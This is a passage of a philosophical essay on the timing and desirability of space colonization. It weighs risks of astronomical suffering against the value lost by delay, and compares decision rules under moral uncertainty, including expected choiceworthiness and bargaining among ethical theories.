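Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilization that never leaves its own star is also worth almost exactly 0. Gambles can extend the scale to negative values. A future is worth −1 if a coin toss between it and the best feasible future is as good as never expanding. It is worth −10 if the best future has to be ten times as likely as the bad one for the gamble to be as good as never expanding.

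Delay can lose at most the value of the future it postpones. A civilization that expects a future worth 0.5 loses almost none of that value by waiting a year, and all of it by waiting forever. Mistaken values can lose the same 0.5 and also leave the civilization with a future worth −1 or −10.

Suppose that launching now gives a 90 percent chance of half the achievable value and a 10 percent chance of a future worth −1. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. If waiting halves the chance of the bad future, the expected value rises to 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.425. That gain of 0.075 is about 100,000 times the value of the galaxies lost by waiting 10,000 years. It would justify waiting about 194,000 years if the hazard is one in a million a year, or about 1,940 years if it is one in 10,000.

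If the bad future is worth −10 instead, launching now is worth 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, and launching after the wait is worth 0.475 − 0.5 = −0.025. Never expanding is worth 0, so it is better than either, even though a good future is at least 90 percent likely in both cases. When the good future is worth 0.5, expanding is better than never expanding only if the chance of the bad future is below a third when the bad future is worth −1, 4.8 percent when it is worth −10, and 0.5 percent when it is worth −100.

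A high hazard rate is no reason to launch while the expected value of launching is negative. A civilization that dies out while it waits has a value of 0, which is a catastrophe for everyone alive but better on this scale than an expansion worth −0.55. In the next table, the chance of the bad future starts at 10 percent and halves every 500 years.

| Hazard per year | Best wait if the bad future is worth −1 | Best wait if it is worth −10 |
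|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4,350 years | 5,750 years |
| One in 10,000 | 1,080 years | 2,480 years |
| One in 1,000 | launch now | 1,160 years |
| One in 550 | launch now | 940 years |

In the last row, which uses Ord's estimate for the present century, a civilization has only an 18 percent chance of surviving a wait of 940 years. If the bad future is worth −10, the civilization should wait anyway. It would have to wait about 535 years at any hazard rate, because the chance of the bad future doesn't fall below 4.8 percent until then.

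### How bad a bad future could be

A bad future might be worth −10 for a factual reason or a moral one. A universe devoted to misery might hold more suffering than the same universe devoted to joy would hold happiness. Or the amounts might be equal, but suffering might matter more than happiness.

In the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagines computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy (hedonium) and hardware that does the same for pain (dolorium). Even small amounts of either would outweigh everything that humans and animals feel. He expects the two to be equally efficient, by symmetry. Pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals because a fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one mating adds only a few. An engineer trying to maximize pleasure would not have to copy that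 imbalance. If Shulman is right, a hedonist should expect a positive total as long as future people make moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and even weak benevolence might be enough for that.

A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage and that artificial minds need not keep the connection. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning, because nobody can say whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride without knowing what a unit of either is. He adds that even if the finished machines were equally efficient, those that produce pain might be cheaper or easier to build. In a 2022 reply on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, Magnus Vinding mentions an Epicurean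 view that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is absent. If that is true, the worst suffering has no equally intense opposite. Symmetry between pleasure and pain is a reasonable starting guess about machines that nobody has built, but it is weak evidence about them.

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, borrows a thought experiment from Althaus to help people find out how much happiness they think it takes to justify suffering. Each person considers a world where 100 people suffer extremely and the rest live in a utopia, then gives the smallest number of happy people that would make the world worth creating. A person who answers a billion wants ten million happy lives for each miserable one. Gottlieb compares this exchange rate with the ratio of happiness to suffering that the person expects in the future. If that person expects one settler in a million to be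 miserable, they should reject the expansion, while someone with the same expectation whose rate is a thousand to one should welcome it.

Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, have high exchange rates between happiness and suffering. The strictest count only suffering, so they consider any expansion that creates suffering worse than none. Others think that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain amount, or simply give suffering more weight. Gottlieb finds the last view the most plausible, but doubts that it would settle whether to expand into space unless the future contained very little happiness relative to its suffering.

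### Where the suffering might come from

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, estimates in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that human colonization of space has about a 70 percent chance of causing more suffering than it prevents. He adds that this figure leaves out happiness and other good things, which expansion would probably also increase. So it is not the probability that the future will be worse than nothing, except for someone who counts only suffering.

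Settlers might seed other planets with wildlife, most of which would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain, and rival powers might simulate wars to plan them. Tomasik also worries about what he calls suffering subroutines, parts of large computer systems that learn from something like pain and people keep running because they are useful.

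Expansion could also relieve suffering, for example if settlers rescued alien animals from predators and hunger. Tomasik doubts that this would make up for the harm. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that ran minds on all of the sun's output, as efficiently as life on Earth uses sunlight, could support about a billion times as many minds as Earth does. If even one in a million of them suffered as Earth's wild animals do, total suffering would rise about a thousandfold.

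Phil Torres, who writes on existential risk, expects space colonization to cause suffering through war. Bostrom had lamented the lives lost by delaying colonization, but Torres wrote in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that "the longer the delay, the better". Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would evolve and redesign themselves until they barely understood each other. Each group would arm itself against neighbours it could not trust, and the neighbours would see this as a threat and arm themselves too.

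Governments on Earth prevent some violence by punishing it, but distance would make this impossible in space. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back. Threats of retaliation would also fail, because a victim with countless neighbours might never learn who had attacked it. Even a peaceful civilization might then strike first out of fear.

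According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that reconstructs the paper, the argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. That is enough for Torres, who relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. But maximin doesn't favour waiting over launching now. In the earlier example both could end at −1, and maximin ignores that waiting halves the chance of this. Only never expanding avoids the risk, so the rule supports staying at home permanently.

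The same post contains an objection that distance should also make war less likely, because settlements 200 light years apart have nothing to fight over. The astronomer Milan Ćirković developed this objection in a formal reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). Like Sandberg, he argues that defenders could destroy whatever an invader wanted, and he adds that billions of undefended stars would be available to take instead. He calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and the energy of more than 3,000 suns converted entirely into radiation. He also thinks that strange new kinds of people would appear on Earth anyway, where they could reach each other far more easily.

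Ćirković's reply is persuasive about wars for plunder but less so about wars driven by fear, since a civilization might attack only to remove a danger. Even if Torres is right about the wars, the future would not necessarily be worse than nothing. A civilization destroyed by its enemies adds no further value, positive or negative. The total becomes negative only if the survivors' lives are bad enough to outweigh the good ones, and people can have lives worth living in dangerous times.

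*The Case Against The Stars* (Peppiatt, 2026) is the most recent full-length case against expansion. Caleb Peppiatt wrote it during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, and it covers factory farms in space, permanent tyrannies, wars and suffering digital minds. Peppiatt argues that we ought not to do something now if it is effectively irreversible, it carries a real risk of catastrophic harm, nobody can yet reliably prevent that harm, and postponing it would not give up comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks that sending out self-copying probes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and sending microbes to seed distant planets all meet these four conditions, so expansion should wait until people have shown that they have robust ways to prevent the suffering. In the online discussion of the paper, Peppiatt explained that settlements within the solar system could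 go ahead, since governments may be able to control them.

### Why the future might be good anyway

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz take the opposite side. They begin by asking what would happen if today's world simply spread into space. They think most people's lives are worth living, but most farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in misery, and there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every person. Whether that future would be good depends on how much those animals count. In their model, it is good if a being's weight is proportional to its number of neurons, and bad if it is proportional to the square root of that number.

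A person has about 86 billion neurons. If an insect has 100,000, a person counts as much as 860,000 insects if we weight them by neuron count, and about 930 if we weight them by the square root of neuron count. In a settlement with a million insects for each person, the insects would together count slightly more than the people under the first method and over a thousand times as much under the second. Nobody knows which method is right, or whether either is, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing their other assumptions could also reverse the result.

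Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. People use their power to get what they value. Some of what our descendants value will probably seem good to us and some will leave us indifferent, but it would be a strange coincidence if they valued precisely the things we consider terrible. On average, then, their deliberate efforts should make the future better by our standards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, though on some it is neutral.

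This argument is strong against the fear that future people will want suffering, but they may cause a great deal of it without wanting to. Factory farming exists because people like cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Gottlieb expects technology to provide what people want without the suffering, as meat grown without animals might. He thinks settlers would have a particular reason to develop it because raising cattle in a space colony is impractical. Tomasik replies in effect that plenty of very intelligent people know how farm animals live and eat them anyway. Settlers would have to care enough to pay for the alternative, unless it was also cheaper.

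Shulman's idea of hedonium, matter organized to produce happiness as efficiently as possible, suggests that happiness created on purpose might outweigh suffering caused by accident. If settlers use 1 percent of their resources to create happiness this way, and the rest on work that causes a thousandth as much suffering per unit of resources, happiness exceeds suffering by about ten to one. If they devote only one part in 10,000 to happiness, suffering exceeds happiness by about ten to one. Whether the total is positive or negative could therefore depend on a small minority who care about creating happiness, and on whether others create suffering on purpose to threaten them.

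Gottlieb also answers a list of dangers compiled by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres. Deudney fears, for example, that machines for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim them at the Earth. Gottlieb accepts this but adds that bases around the solar system could also stop natural asteroids sooner, so it is unclear whether the total danger would rise. He likewise asks how much worse each of the other dangers would be than if everyone stayed on Earth. He hesitantly concludes that we should colonize space, but says that nothing in the case for settlement requires us to begin now.

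### Dangers that waiting may not remove

The example in which waiting halves the chance of a bad future assumes that time can remove the causes of bad futures. Time may help with honest mistakes, such as not realizing that a program feels pain. But the worst futures may come from rulers who don't care. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, so they see little value in leaving the decision about space to later generations. Tomasik shares this doubt. He thinks that if people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

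Suppose that half of the 10 percent chance of a bad future comes from mistakes and half from such rulers, and that waiting removes only the mistakes. The chance then never falls below 5 percent. If the bad future is worth −10, the expected value of launching never rises above −0.025, however long the civilization waits. For launching to be worthwhile, the civilization would have to use the time to stop such rulers from gaining power, which moral philosophy alone is unlikely to achieve.

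*Omelas and Space Colonization* acknowledges that no amount of preparation would reduce the risk of a dystopia to zero. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could compensate for a single dystopia therefore opposes expansion altogether, not just expansion now.

### If others expand instead

Never expanding is worth 0 only if the galaxies stay empty. Ćirković criticizes Torres for leaving out the possibility that other species will settle them and cause at least as much suffering as we would. Tomasik gives an example in which human settlement is worth −0.5 and alien settlement −1. If aliens would settle the galaxies in our place with probability P, staying home is worth −P, so humans should expand only if P is above one half.

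But humane people might lose control of the expansion they started. If there is an even chance of this, and the result would be as bad as alien settlement, human expansion is worth −0.75, and P has to be above 75 percent. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident when we know so little about how common aliens are. He also notes that human settlements might not contain less suffering than alien ones, since the minds humans create would resemble our own and might be more likely to feel pain as we do.

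Under Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilizations, P would be close to 1, so on Tomasik's figures humans ought to expand. This gives them a reason to expand eventually but little reason to hurry, because even in that crowded universe a wait of 10,000 years loses very little territory. If the wait raises the value of their expansion from −0.55 to −0.025, the improvement applies to all the remaining territory.

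### A permanent "not yet"

A civilization that never expands can lose at most what it could have gained by expanding, but that could be almost everything. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and a bad one −1, a civilization that refuses to expand because of a 10 percent chance of the bad future gives up an expected 0.35, more than the value of a one in three chance of the best future. If it has overestimated the danger, its mistake is as permanent as a bad expansion would have been, because it will eventually die out. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, expects some of the risks to do far more harm than all the good humanity could achieve, yet he regards settling space as humanity's best chance of long-term survival. He recommends building institutions to govern settlement, which could make it safer without ruling it out.

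Peppiatt's rule is much stricter than a comparison of expected values. It counts a risk as serious if its probability is reliably above zero, however small. Suppose a long wait has reduced the chance of a bad future to one in a million. If a good future is worth 0.5 and a bad one −10, launching then has an expected value of 0.49999. The rule would still forbid launching if nobody could reliably prevent the remaining risk. A comparison of expected values would rule out launching only if the bad future were worth less than about −500,000.

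Peppiatt's fourth condition, that postponing expansion must leave its benefits available later, limits how long the rule can apply. A thousand-year wait nearly meets this condition if the annual risk of losing the chance to expand is one in a million, but at one in 1,000 the civilization would lose that chance 63 percent of the time. If reliable safeguards never arrive, refusing to launch without them gives up all the benefits, and the condition fails. The argument therefore supports delaying expansion but cannot by itself support ruling it out forever.

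Despite his 70 percent estimate, Tomasik advises people who share his concerns not to try to prevent expansion. He thinks they would almost certainly fail and would turn others against the cause of reducing suffering. He would rather they offer to accept settlement if the settlers agree to conditions, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that suffer. Most people who want to live in space could accept those terms without giving up much.

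## Choosing when the right ethical view is uncertain

A civilization that postpones its launch until it knows which ethical view is correct is still making a choice with consequences, and making it while in doubt about its values. Suppose a civilization divides its confidence, or credence, among four views. Suppose also that it is fairly safe, with a hazard rate of one in a million a year, and that its values are slowly improving.

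| View | Credence | Best launch date | Best pace of development at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 40 percent | Hardly matters | Fast, because medicine saves living people |
| Total | 30 percent | In several thousand years | Cautious, because survival matters most |
| Total, discounted at 1.5 percent a year | 20 percent | Now | Fast |
| Suffering-focused | 10 percent | When almost no settler would be miserable | Cautious |

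### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view with the highest credence. Here that is the person-affecting view, so the civilization would hurry its medical research and ignore the interests of future settlers. Under this rule, it should launch tomorrow if doing so would entertain a few living people, even though it is 40 percent confident that this would be a terrible mistake.

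Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object that the rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the civilization's 40 percent consists of 22 percent for the present-people view and 18 percent for the necessary-people view. If these count as two theories, the total view becomes the favourite and the launch is postponed by thousands of years, even though nobody has changed their mind.

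The rule can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose a civilization favours the person-affecting view this century and the total view the next. In each century it faces a choice that matters slightly on its current favourite and enormously on the other view. If it follows its favourite both times, it makes one small gain and one enormous loss on each view, so it does worse on both than if it had made the opposite choices. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this problem also affects several other rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories.

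### Weighing credence against stakes

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness applies expected-value reasoning to uncertainty about ethics. An option's choiceworthiness on an ethical view is how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that view were correct. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by their credence in that view and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total.

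Greaves and Ord apply this rule to space settlement, with credence divided between the total view and a person-affecting view. They suppose that present people give up 10 percent of their quality of life for a century, which is equivalent to losing ten years of life on Earth. In return, people settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life on each planet, which is equivalent to a billion years of life on Earth. The gain on the total view is therefore 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the rule favors settlement unless credence in the total view is less than about a hundred-millionth of credence in the person-affecting view. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the gain is still 50 times the loss.

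The total view dominates because its stakes grow with the number of settlers, while the sacrifice present people make stays the same size. Greaves and Ord show that, if the population is large enough, it also overpowers the average view, on which only average wellbeing matters, and views on which each extra person adds less value than the last.

The same thing happens with the launch date. A settled universe of 10^32 people that lasted a billion years would contain 10^41 years of life. Medicine that gave everyone now alive 1,400 more years would add about 10^13. The civilization should therefore give up that medicine if doing so improved the expected value of its expansion by one part in 10^27. In effect, it would act on the total view and wait about 4,700 years, even though it thinks that view is probably false.

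### When suffering dominates instead

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, notes that the stakes grow without limit on asymmetric views, which count suffering for more than happiness, just as they do on the total view. Suppose that one settler in a million is miserable, and that a miserable life matters k times as much on the suffering-focused view as a happy life does on the total view. With 10 percent credence in the suffering-focused view and 30 percent in the total view, the suffering-focused view outweighs the total view if k is above about three million. If k is 30 million, the civilization should wait until fewer than one settler in ten million would be miserable, however many galaxies it loses by waiting.

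A critical-level view, on which a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, can have a similar effect. Greaves and Ord show that a 40 percent credence in the total view and a 10 percent credence in a critical-level view are together equivalent to a 50 percent credence in a single critical-level view with a threshold one fifth as high. If the settlers' wellbeing would be below this lower threshold, expansion makes the world worse on the combined view, and a larger expansion makes it worse still.

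These results depend on k, and there is no obvious way to measure it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Moorhouse, suggests that someone who counts only suffering might agree with a utilitarian about how bad a given amount of suffering is. In that case k is about 1, and the total view easily wins. MacAskill himself estimates, in draft work, that moral uncertainty should lead us to give suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Even at a weight of 10, an expansion is good if fewer than one settler in eleven is as miserable as the others are happy.

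### Whether stakes are comparable

Some philosophers think that comparing the size of value differences across ethical views is meaningless. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with a choice between four people with a wellbeing of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. The larger group is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so it seems that someone with equal credence in both should choose the larger group. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its units. Multiplying its values by a million would change none of its rankings, yet the same reasoning would then favor the smaller group.

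Tarsney replies that some theories share enough principles to be compared exactly. The total, discounting and person-affecting views seem to be such a group, since they agree about how good it is to cure a living person today and disagree about who else counts, and for how much. Greaves and Ord relied on this agreement in their calculation. It helps less with the suffering-focused view, which could agree with the total view about how bad pain is or about how good an ordinary happy life is, but not both.

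Another method rescales the theories, regardless of their content, so that each has the same range between the best and worst possible outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the method would have had to cut the weight of views like the total view by a factor of a billion, even though those views now implied that far more was at stake. A better version equalizes the variance of each theory's values across possible outcomes. Greaves and Ord leave open whether the total view would dominate at realistic population sizes under methods of this kind.

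The method used to compare value across ethical views can reverse a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe option that has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia to a gamble that has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. They divide credence equally among three utilitarian views that differ in whether value has a ceiling or a floor. Setting the gap in value between extinction and the best future equal across the views makes the gamble far worse than extinction. Setting the variance of value equal makes the two options almost tied. Matching the views in pairs by what they have in common makes the gamble much better than the safe option.

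### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Even if the stakes can be compared across views, it seems wrong for a view one is almost sure is false to settle the decision. Suppose the civilization also has a one-in-a-billion credence in a view on which one miserable life outweighs 10^20 happy ones. That credence would be enough to forbid any launch that would leave one settler in a million miserable. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss override near-certainties.

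The defence of fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, yet most people would save the thousand. They then report an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Start with the certain option, and repeatedly make the probability 1 percent smaller and the prize vastly larger. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. To avoid preferring that gamble to the original certainty, one must say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a 1 percent smaller chance of winning it. (One could also deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is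 better than A.)

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible objections to their own view that the far future matters most, and say the question remains unsettled. The objection may have less force here, because a civilization with a 30 percent credence in the total view is not acting on a remote possibility. Greaves and Ord think nobody who knows the state of population ethics should have a credence in the total view much below 1 percent. They compare relying on the total view to insuring a house that will probably never burn down. They accept that one might reasonably see its dominance as evidence against expected choiceworthiness, but anyone who does so needs another rule.

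### Letting the views bargain

Nick Bostrom has suggested treating competing moral theories like delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, turn this into a calculation using John Nash's formula for bargaining between people. Each delegate scores every option on her own scale. For each delegate, the method subtracts the score she would get if the talks failed, then raises the remaining gain to the power of the credence in her view. Multiplying the four results gives the option's rating, and the option with the highest rating wins. If one delegate multiplied all her scores by a million, every rating would rise by the same factor and the ranking would not change. The method therefore doesn't require comparing stakes between views, and a delegate gains no advantage by claiming that hers are astronomical.

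In the next table, each delegate gives three packages illustrative scores from 0 to 100, where no deal scores 0. The discounting delegate's score of 85 is based on the assumption that early settlers would travel at only 2 percent of the speed of light, so most of the discounted value would arise at home.

| Delegate | Credence | Fast at home, launch now | Fast at home, launch later | Slow at home, launch later |
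|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 40 percent | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 30 percent | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Discounting | 20 percent | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | 10 percent | 0 | 90 | 100 |

With scores as fractions of 100, fast development with late launches rates 0.93. The other two packages rate 0 because each leaves at least one delegate with nothing, and the best lottery between them rates 0.51. Fast development with late launches rates highest because the delegates care most about different things. The person-affecting and discounting delegates get rapid progress in medicine and industry, and the other two get delayed launches.

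This works only if the delegates negotiate both questions together. If they negotiated only the launch date, the person-affecting delegate would have no preference, and the formula would yield a lottery with a one-in-three chance of launching immediately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because real decision-makers can never negotiate every issue at once. They also dislike that bargaining sometimes treats dividing resources among causes as no better or worse than tossing a weighted coin for the whole amount. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better, though someone who finds fanaticism intolerable might disagree.

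### Where the bargain breaks down

The middle package requires a civilization to develop quickly and still prevent launches, although the same industry could build probes. If a failed ban is as bad as launching now for the delegates who want delay, the package remains the best deal only while the chance of failure is below about 56 percent. In the earlier example of a thousand groups that might evade a ban, the risk reaches that level after about 800 years. If a ban is certain to fail, only the two extreme packages remain. Under the formula, the best deal is then a lottery weighted by the credences, with a 60 percent chance of fast development and immediate launches and a 40 percent chance of holding back everything, including medicine.

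Faster ships would also strain the deal. If settlers could travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the discounting delegate would lose nearly all the value she counts if launches came late, because most of it would come from nearby stars. Bargaining would then give immediate launches a chance of about 30 percent. The delegates might do better to allow a few supervised settlements at the nearest stars, if they could stop those settlements from sending out their own probes.

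Dividing resources instead of negotiating a joint policy would not solve this. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a version of bargaining in which each theory's representative receives resources in proportion to one's credence in that theory. This suits charitable giving, where one person can fund both medicine and research on the far future. But a representative with a fifth of a rich civilization's resources would have more than enough to launch probes, and the others could not undo the expansion with the remaining four fifths.

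The result also depends on what happens without a deal. The table assumed that each delegate would then get the score of their worst option. If development instead continued and anyone could launch, the discounting delegate would score her full 100 without a deal. The formula considers only deals that leave nobody worse off, so she could veto a delay that would reduce her score to 85, even if the civilization gave her view a credence of only 1 percent.
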